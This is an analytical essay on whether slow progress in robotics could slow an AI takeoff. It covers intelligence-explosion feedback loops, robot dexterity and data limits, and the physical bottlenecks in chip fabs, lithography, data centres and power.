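# Slow Robotics Progress as a Brake on AI Takeoff

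## The feedback loops in AI progress and where robots come in

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, with large effects on the economy. People who study it disagree a good deal about how long it would last. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. One expects a burst of AI progress lasting three to twelve months, with industry catching up afterwards. The other expects AI, technology and industry to speed up gradually over five to twenty years. Part of the disagreement is about physical infrastructure. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and for now people build them. Robots might take over that work one day, but AI has advanced much faster at thinking work than robots have at physical work, so slow robotics could hold a takeoff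 back.

A takeoff could take the form of an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capabilities. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published in 1966). He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a machine better than itself. The better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

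Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. They judge that it has not started, though automation is already far along. They cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level that would trigger an explosion.

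Good's argument is only about design. But AI runs on chips, and a better chip design adds no computing power until a factory makes the chips.

### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides Good's single feedback loop into three. In each loop, AI does some of the work of improving AI and, after a delay, a better AI does that work again.

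In the software loop, AI does the job of the technical staff at AI companies. It devises training algorithms, produces training data and finds post-training enhancements, which are improvements to a model after its main training run. This yields better AI on the same chips, without anyone having to build new hardware, and a developer can use it in the next round almost at once. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new leading model, though post-training enhancements take much less time. The loop still depends on existing chips, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on them, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stall it. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs to stay useful, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

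The chip technology loop covers research and design at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Advances in this loop provide more computing power per chip from the same number of fabs (chip factories). A fab has to adopt the new technology and then print enough new chips to matter, which takes many months. It can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but an improvement to ASML's machines helps only after someone builds and installs the improved machine. Human workers can keep doing all of this physical work while AI supplies the ideas.

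In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the physical work too. They mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the fabs. Developers use the additional chips to train better AI and run more of it, and that AI designs better robots for the next round of fabs. This loop has a delay of years because fabs take so long to build. An engineer at a Samsung fab says in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that an advanced fab takes two to four years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) If each model took three months to train, a developer could train eight to sixteen models one after another in that time.

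Forethought concedes that the division into three is somewhat arbitrary. Chip production in particular includes tasks that take very different amounts of time. Assembling a fab from its final parts is far quicker than making the machines that make the machines that make ASML's equipment.

A feedback loop produces an explosion only if doubling the effort that goes in more than doubles what comes out. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. Otherwise, progress gets an initial push and then slows. Forethought put the chance of meeting this condition at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Production ranks highest because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot technology raises output to more than double. The software figure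 may now be a little low, since Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of output for each doubling of input, though from limited data. Even so, on Forethought's numbers, the loop that needs robots is the most likely to keep accelerating once it gets going, but it also takes the longest to get going.

### Why chip production comes last

Forethought expects AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves and watch their own staff doing it. Software improvements also take effect after only a short delay, which gives anyone in a hurry a reason to start there.

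Chip research also counts as computer work under Forethought's definition, but it is harder for AI to learn. Specialists hold much of the knowledge and pass it on through apprenticeship, and they don't work at AI companies. Their tasks are also more varied. Testing an idea for a chip usually requires an experiment in a laboratory or a fab, so an AI in training gets feedback slowly.

Chip production adds physical tasks across the whole semiconductor supply chain. Only this loop requires machines to take over physical work, and Forethought notes that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI. The earlier loops keep running when the later ones begin, so a takeoff could go through a software explosion, and then a second one driven by software and chip technology together, while people still did all the physical work. The third kind, which Forethought calls a full-stack intelligence explosion,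 could not happen if people still did all of that work.

The prediction about software looks sound so far, since AI already writes much of the code at AI companies. The rest is a forecast, and the gaps between the steps might be small. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, says she expects companies to automate the physical and the software work in parallel, as they are already trying to do. The delays could also shrink. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a large software explosion improves technology so much that new chips and fabs arrive far sooner than they would today.

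### The industrial explosion

Robots that can build chip fabs can presumably build other things, including more robots. Davidson and Hadshar explored this idea two months later in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. It would feed back into AI progress by expanding the supply of energy and computing power.

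They expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion, because physical tasks are more wide-ranging than cognitive ones and data about them is expensive to collect. They also expect it to run more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that robot technology improves more slowly than AI does, though the evidence for this is thin. They guess that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, while the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, so the ranges for robots and chips overlap. The second reason is stronger. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, whereas it would take years of building factories to get from the first perfect humanoid robot to millions of them.

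Davidson and Hadshar sketch three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI system. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI follow their work and advise them in real time. The same data would let it reorganise whole factories and coordinate many people on one complicated project. This stage needs no progress in robotics, so it could come early, and people who had lost desk jobs to AI could join the manual workforce. The stage ends when people are working about as efficiently as they can.

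The second stage is autonomous robot factories. Machines gradually take over, while people keep the tasks at which they still have a strong advantage, until robots do every task better than the best manual workers. Machines in many factories would make the parts for more machines, so the system as a whole would reproduce. The phrase "self-replicating robots" is misleading because no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because today's equipment is designed for human workers, and later ones could take whatever shape suited the job. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year.

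The third stage, nanotechnology, is the most speculative. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than bigger organisms, so machines that had reached the speed limit at one size could build faster by working at a smaller one. In the extreme case, atomic-scale machines would assemble nearly anything that physics allows.

Robots also affect AI progress through demand for AI. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots an intelligence explosion eventually fizzles out, because AI runs out of useful work that it can do by thinking alone. Once everybody has a hundred experts checking each small decision, another AI chip earns less than it costs to make, and companies stop buying chips. Robots would give AI more useful work to do.

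### The brake argument

The case for slow robotics as a brake on takeoff comes to this:

1. The later stages of a takeoff need many more chips, factories and power plants than exist now.
2. Building and running these takes physical labour, and the supply of that labour limits how fast they can grow.
3. Robots cannot yet do most of this work, and they improve slowly even when AI improves fast.
4. Nothing else can replace robots soon on the scale required.
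5. So the later stages wait until robots are good enough and numerous enough.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* supports the third premise by arguing that progress in robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem". Robots lack training data, and their hands and touch sensors aren't as good as a person's. New hardware also has to be tested in the real world. A commenter on the essay sets out the rest of the argument as a scenario in which somebody invents superintelligent AI, but at first there are too few robots and their hardware isn't good enough. People therefore have to build the factories and do much of the research that leads to better robots. Better robots and more energy speed up the next round, until eventually the loop runs without people. The commenter expects a substantial delay between the invention of the AI and that point, because factories and power plants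 take years to build. Opponents of the argument dispute different premises.

Some deny the first premise, that a takeoff needs much more hardware. If the software feedback loop can produce explosive progress by itself, AI running on today's chips could become far more capable than people. Chan and colleagues concentrate on that possibility because manufacturing and construction delay any increase in hardware. The Samsung engineer doesn't rule it out either.

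The engineer disputes the second premise, particularly the idea that labour limits chip output. Advanced fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* attributes the limits to ASML's output of machines, the months a silicon wafer spends in production, and trial runs that nobody can replace with a simulation. The engineer guesses from experience that even if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow alongside AGI, they would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. If that is about right, a lack of robots is not the main constraint on chip production.

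The third premise, that robots can't do the work and will improve slowly, is the most disputed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, holds that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the bottleneck. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but those machines lacked a cheap and competent controller. Another commenter at Inference Magazine similarly argues that people learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that couldn't match them would hardly be the product of an intelligence explosion. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman also describes a future in which AI rapidly overcomes the problems of robot control and a rush to build billions of robots follows.

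The fourth premise is that nothing can substitute for robots. Binder disagrees, arguing that ordinary workers freed from most tasks by machines could do the few that machines still couldn't. Cotra suggests two other substitutes. AI could skip conventional robots and go straight to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, or it could direct unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could maintain and expand itself without any human labour within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Yet Lee accepts that AI-directed human labour could work in principle a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He thinks it would require tens of millions of people, though, and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it.

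## Why robots lag behind AI that works with text and code

Robots are already common in places that people can arrange to suit them. More than four million industrial robots work worldwide, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. Most are arms that weld car bodies, pack goods or assemble electronics. They usually stand in isolated cells because they can injure people and cannot adapt. If a metal panel is slightly out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot. But when everything is in place, such machines can run a whole factory. SemiAnalysis describes one, owned by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, that makes a smartphone every second with no human workers.

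The brake argument is about work that nobody can arrange neatly for a robot, such as building a power station or fixing a machine that has broken in a new way. That takes a general-purpose robot, which could do many jobs in unfamiliar places. Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to make one. In her debate with Lee, Cotra put production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids and accepted that they aren't very useful yet.

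The robots that do earn money in changing conditions, such as Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters and Waymo's robotaxis, have narrow jobs and get help from human operators when they are stuck.

### What the newest robots can do

Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that the humanlike robot hands in such videos perform one particular task and do badly at anything else. Trials with a count of failures are more useful.

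One way to control a general-purpose robot is with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a very large one and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one arm to the other and plug it into a power strip. It usually succeeded when the charger started near its position in the training recordings, but only about half the time when the researchers moved things. Successful runs in the familiar layout took a median of 114 seconds, while a person takes a few seconds.

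Simulated tests show the same weakness. ScaleVLA succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on two standard sets of tabletop tasks. When the researchers changed the objects or the surroundings, its average fell to 45%, though none of the smaller models in the comparison passed 31%. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, it reached 55% after training on a hundred demonstrations of each task.

General-purpose AI can also drive robots without any robot-specific training. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a Joint Research Team connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to eight real robots, ranging from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received written guidance from a person but no demonstrations, and normally had an hour for each trial.

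| Task on a real robot | Controller | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 18 | Joint Research Team |
| Plugging in a charger, familiar layout | ScaleVLA | 9 of 10 | Yu and colleagues |
| Plugging in a charger, changed layout | ScaleVLA | 8 of 15 | Yu and colleagues |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 4 | Joint Research Team |
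| Finding its way and searching (one robot) | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 23 | Joint Research Team |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 11 | Joint Research Team |

The samples are small and the robots differ from row to row, but the gap between 17 out of 18 and 0 out of 11 is too large to be due to chance. Astra can move solid objects around a table but does much worse with soft materials, tight fits and long searches.

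GPT-6 Astra is also extremely slow at controlling robots. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that a single manipulation trial on a simulated humanoid took over an hour, and that Astra spent about 90% of each run computing what to do next. Thirty seconds of walking required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot's surroundings would keep changing. When the Joint Research Team let time keep running during calls in a simulated home, Astra correctly concluded that it should turn off the burner under an egg, but the egg had charred by the time it did so.

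AI-controlled robots don't have to be this slow. ScaleVLA produces its next batch of movements in about 0.4 seconds because it skips written reasoning. Google seems to be working on the problem too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google announced on 17 November, as "a faster model for general purpose robotics".

A developer can also combine the approaches by having a trained robot model propose movements and Astra correct them. In Galbot's simulated two-armed tasks, this succeeded 24 times out of 50, compared with 13 for Astra alone.

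On longer jobs, a robot can also undo its own work. In one simulated task, Astra put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust an earcup, pulled the headphones off and ran out of time before hanging them up again.

### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no comparable stock of data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

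That figure is already out of date. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a model trained on more than 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, of real-world robot movements. That is roughly ten times the earlier amount, reached within a year of Goldberg's editorial, but it still leaves a gap of about 9,000 times. If robot data kept growing tenfold every year, it would catch up in about four years, though one increase is weak evidence of a trend.

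The comparison also overstates how much robot data a robot needs, because developers can build a robot model on top of one that has already learned about objects and space from text and images. When Yu and colleagues tested how much this helps, their largest model succeeded 88% of the time on one set of simulated tasks after ten demonstrations per task, slightly better than a much smaller model did after fifty. Astra picked up rigid objects with no demonstrations. The gap is real, but closing it probably doesn't require 100,000 years' worth of work.

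There are several ways to get more data, and each has a catch.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. These recordings are exactly the data needed to train a robot model, but a person has to make each one. They are also crude. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators get no standard feedback about force at the wrist and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

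Robots can practise far more cheaply in simulation than in the real world. Simulation works well for teaching them to fly, walk and even do backflips, but badly for teaching them to handle objects. Grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points where surfaces touch, all of which are hard to measure and model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

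**Human video.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and stacking things. But flat video doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions or record how hard they pressed. Brooks reports that the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla are nevertheless betting on video of people using their hands. Figure plans to train its robots on first-person video of everyday activity, and Tesla has workers wear camera rigs for simple tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

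**Working robots.** Goldberg prefers to collect data by putting robots into paid jobs and saving what they record. Ambi, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But data from parcel sorters mostly covers parcels, and a general-purpose robot that could collect broader data doesn't exist yet. Goldberg would therefore expand gradually from one skill to similar ones, using conventional engineering to make the early robots reliable enough to sell. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on such engineering or on ever more data.

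AI that writes code can also make mistakes faster and with less risk of damage. A program can fail a test thousands of times overnight, while a robot has to make each attempt in real time and may break something. SemiAnalysis reports that Google ran 14 robot arms for 3,000 hours just to get reliable grasping, and the system never left the laboratory.

### Hands and touch

Brooks thinks the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He has built robots for decades, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He says that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers had first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what people need in order to understand it. They knew how to do this because people had already developed telephones, cameras and writing to store and transmit sounds, pictures and words. Nobody has an equivalent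 technology for touch. If dexterity depends on touch, a machine that learns from video alone is missing the most important information.

Strong evidence shows that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match she can't pick up, and takes about four times as long.

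Robot hands are far behind human hands in both touch and strength. Inference Magazine cites one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could lift 9, and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, only 4. Electric motors perform much worse as they get smaller, so it is hard to make good ones that fit into a finger. Most working robots instead use suction cups or a simple gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

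Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that factory work often requires things she couldn't do, such as reaching into a space she can't see and pulling out the right object. Another reader thought robots could replace touch with other sensors, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks didn't dispute this; he was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

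A third reader made the comparison that seems to me most troubling for Brooks. Sceptics used to say that a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never experienced. They were largely wrong, and sceptics could turn out to be wrong about touch too.

The charger trials give this some support. ScaleVLA used only three cameras and the robot's own position readings, and it still got the plug into the socket nine times out of ten. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that current approaches won't learn such tasks. But the trials tested one task, with simple grippers, and performance dropped sharply once the charger moved.

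### Reliability, wear and repair

On a long job, less than one percentage point of accuracy per step can separate a useless robot from a good one. Suppose a job has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing the job (0.99^100). At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 99%.

If a robot gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step, and it completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. Astra is fairly good at recovering from mistakes in simulation. On a difficult set of two-armed tasks, the Joint Research Team found that giving it up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 82%. Robots get fewer second chances in the real world, where they can't undo a spill and a safety stop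 usually ends the trial if a gripper hits the table too hard.

How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm its failures do. SemiAnalysis says that replacing a human worker often requires accuracy of about 99.99%. Ambi's sorting machines sell even though they fall short of that. Goldberg's figures imply that each one handles roughly 500 packages an hour and drops a few of them, so its success rate is only a little over 99%. A dropped parcel does very little harm if somebody is there to pick it up, but dropping a tray of silicon wafers would be much more serious.

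High reliability is also slow to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need to see about 30,000 successes in a row. At ScaleVLA's pace of 114 seconds per attempt, that would take one robot about 40 days of nonstop work. Published trials on real robots often have ten or fifteen attempts. Lee makes a similar point about Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict from that figure how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

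Even a robot that makes no mistakes needs durable hardware. Lee contrasts a prototype, which runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, with the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week won't pay for itself, however clever its software is. The Joint Research Team had milder hardware problems. Finger joints stalled under load and one hand heated up to 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated, ending both attempts to collect flowers.

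Walking humanoids also fall over. They stay upright by pumping energy into their legs, and in a fall that energy goes into whatever the legs hit. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy by at least eight, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger matters less in a factory without people, but for now it keeps humanoids out of many of the places where they are supposed to work.

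For these reasons, a simpler robot is often the better buy. Lee points out that a cheap, durable robot can do 90% of many tasks if a person sets a box of parts next to it.

### Moravec's paradox

People often explain the lag with Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His explanation was that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people aren't especially good at it.

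This is still accurate as a description. Astra can plan a task and write its own control programs, but it failed in all eleven attempts to push a plug into a socket.

It works less well as an explanation. Skilled handwork is harder to automate than walking, even though animals walked long before any of them used tools. If a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it was to automate, walking would be harder. Lee observes that dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is difficult. Vision is ancient too, yet machine learning has transformed computer vision since 2012.

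The amount of practice available to machines predicts the order in which they acquired skills better than evolution does. Engineers can simulate walking accurately, so robots can practice it as much as needed, and the internet has plenty of pictures for training AI to see. But nobody can yet simulate a fingertip on a slippery object well enough to train a robot, or download a record of what the fingertip felt. Evolution may well explain why people keep underestimating the problem, but it gives little reason to think the lag would persist if robots had plenty of data and better hands.

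### Bodies or brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much more today's robots could do if a much better AI controlled them. Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use mainly because their "brains" are bad, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are also nowhere near good enough. The disagreement matters for takeoff because a company can copy better software to every robot it has, but it has to manufacture better bodies.

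The cleanest way to test this is to change the AI model and keep the robot the same. Yu and colleagues did so on their charger task, keeping the same training recordings and movement-generating component as well. The robot succeeded four times out of ten with a small underlying model and nine times out of ten with the largest. Galbot's team found a bigger difference in simulation. On ten single-arm tasks, mostly picking things up and placing them, Astra succeeded in 49 out of 50 trials, against 18 for π0.5, a specialised robot model.

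Teleoperation supports the same conclusion, because every successful recording of a person steering a robot through a task proves that the robot's body can do that task. The Joint Research Team saw something similar with a pair of robotic hands. Astra failed to grasp anything in three attempts, but after a person wrote scripts for the grasps, it succeeded in all three with the same hands.

A robot's brain needs more than general intelligence, however. Astra is probably a far better reasoner than ScaleVLA's underlying model, yet it never managed to insert a plug. The robots were different, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that models need specific practice at fine control. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that another evaluation of Astra also found it good at understanding meaning but limited in precise control.

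The evidence that robots' bodies hold them back is mostly about cost, speed and endurance. In the match experiment, a woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match but took four times as long, which suggests that poor touch would slow down even an ideal controller. Overheating motors and worn joints are harder to compensate for with better control. A better controller might strain the hardware less, but it can't make a battery last all day.

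Cotra and Lee are therefore partly talking about different things. A robot's brain seems to be the main limit on which tasks it can do, at least among tasks that a remote operator could manage with the same machine. Its body limits whether it can do them cheaply, quickly and for years. An industry that has to build fabs and power plants would need robots with both the brains and the bodies for the work.

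Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robotic hand today, or whether nobody knows how to make one. She also said that she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robot control made no progress over the next couple of years, but the results with Astra and ScaleVLA make that lack of progress look unlikely. Lee is watching the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair, which hour-long trials can't establish.

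## The physical work behind chips, factories and electricity

The supply chain for AI computing power runs from mines through chip factories to data centres and the power plants they need. The share of work done by machines ranges from nearly all in some parts of this chain to almost none in others. Better robots would speed up only the parts delayed by a shortage of workers, and delays often have other causes.

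The industry measures AI data centres in gigawatts, each roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in an interview in early 2026 that companies were adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year. By his figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced type, 6,000 of a slightly older type and 170,000 memory wafers. The finished one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion.

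### Mines and wafers

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a fab builds many chips at once. Suppliers extract the silicon from quartz, purify it, grow it into large crystals and saw the crystals into discs. Furnaces and saws do most of the processing, while people work in the mines and look after the equipment. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, expected wafer shipments to grow from 12.8 billion square inches in 2025 to 15.5 billion in 2028, or about 6.5% a year. This sales forecast doesn't measure how fast suppliers could grow if AI companies needed more wafers.

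Fabs also need metals, gases, chemicals and spare parts from thousands of other businesses. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate these businesses than a fab. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this work eventually, so nobody has to design a special machine for every task. Lee thinks people will be hard to remove because the leftover work is so spread out. For example, if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the last 1%.

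### Lithography machines

Lithography prints the pattern of a chip by shining light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. A laser hits tiny droplets of tin to make them give off EUV light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs the light onto the wafer. An advanced wafer goes through about 20 rounds of EUV printing, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres.

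Building these machines is closer to craft work than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss work on the mirrors, and says nobody could train more quickly. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it there. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and many of those have specialised suppliers of their own.

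Even so, output is rising quickly. ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). By October 2026, ASML had concluded that even this wouldn't satisfy its customers and was looking for ways to expand further.

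A few months earlier, Patel had predicted that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. It may now reach that rate two years sooner. Patel said growth was slow because ASML and its suppliers had been through many booms and busts and didn't believe that demand for AI chips would grow as much as he expected. His forecast may have been too low partly because some of the bottleneck was caution, which large orders can overcome.

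ASML can also increase each machine's output. Tom's Hardware reports that a model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and these add capacity faster than buying new machines or building space for them.

Patel calculates that printing the chips for one gigawatt takes about three and a half EUV machines working for a year. He expects chipmakers to have about 700 machines by 2030. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, seven to ten times the rate in early 2026. Some will make chips for phones and computers instead, so the real figure should be lower, but he also assumes that a machine processes only 75 wafers an hour, far below its rated maximum. Lithography may well become the tightest limit on AI chips, as Patel expects from about 2028, but it leaves room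 for much growth before then.

### Building and running a fab

Fabs are unusually hard to build. Patel says the air inside has to change completely every three seconds to keep dust off the wafers. Workers pour the concrete, put up the steel and install the pipes and machines, mostly in a fixed order, because equipment can't go in until the structure is finished. Patel estimates that construction takes two to three years, and he expects a shortage of finished cleanrooms to limit chip production in 2026 and 2027. Some companies are looking for shortcuts, such as the memory maker Micron, which bought an existing fab in Taiwan that had been making older kinds of chips.

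Long construction times delay the response to new demand, but they don't limit how many fabs companies can build at once. According to SEMI figures reported in SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029*, companies were due to start building 20 large fabs and production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027, while the number starting production would rise from 13 to 23. Robots could help by finishing each fab sooner and by providing enough labor to build more of them at the same time.

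Technicians still have to maintain and repair the machines in a finished fab, and they are in short supply in the United States. The Samsung engineer cites a Semiconductor Industry Association projection that 39% of chip technician jobs could be vacant by 2030, and a McKinsey estimate of a shortage of 90,000 skilled technicians.

But more technicians wouldn't shorten the months each wafer spends going through thousands of processing steps. When a company introduces a new manufacturing process, it also has to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. The engineer says this has usually taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. Simulations can't replace trial runs because nobody fully understands how the steps interact. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day.

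AI could analyse the results of each run much faster than people can, but it would still have to wait for the fab to process the wafers. If a run takes three months, a fab can complete at most four rounds a year in which each builds on the results of the last, although it can test many variations in each round.

Much of what workers learn from these trials never gets into a textbook. It is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

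Cotra replies that companies could train AI on the work of these experts, since automating it would be profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both seem possible. Training on the experts' work would be much faster, but it would have to happen while the experts were still there and willing to help. An AI learning by trial and error would have to wait as long as anyone else for wafers to be processed.

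After the wafers leave the fab, other machines cut them up, test the chips and package them. Packaging connects processors and memory so that they work as one unit. It was the main shortage in AI chips a couple of years ago, but Patel says suppliers expanded capacity fairly quickly because packaging is much simpler than making the chips. SEMI (2026) reports that sales of packaging equipment grew by 21% in 2025 and forecasts another 10% in 2026.

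### Data centres and power

Data centres are much quicker to build than fabs. They usually take less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months. Factories supply finished servers, but electricians, plumbers and network technicians have to connect everything on site.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, said that about 5,000 people were working at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 people. Building 200 gigawatts would take about 800,000, his rough figure for the number of electricians in the United States.

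Dylan Patel agreed that labour is "a humongous constraint" and expected electricians' wages to double or triple. He thought robots might start to help, but he expected more from moving the work into factories. Companies in Asia could ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network cables already in place, so workers on site would have far less to connect. Builders can also bring in workers for a few months and pay them very well, because wages are a small expense compared with the chips. More robots would probably help soonest at this stage of the supply chain, but the industry also has good alternatives to them here.

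People also keep the data centres running. Patel says companies have to pull out around 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installing them. A technician can fix some of these by plugging them back in, but others have to go back to the manufacturer.

Running 200 gigawatts of chips would take 240 to 260 gigawatts of power after losses in transmission and cooling, plus some spare capacity for maintenance. The three companies that make the most efficient large gas turbines can produce only about 60 gigawatts' worth a year for all their customers. Elon Musk has said one turbine blade he looked at was unavailable until after 2030.

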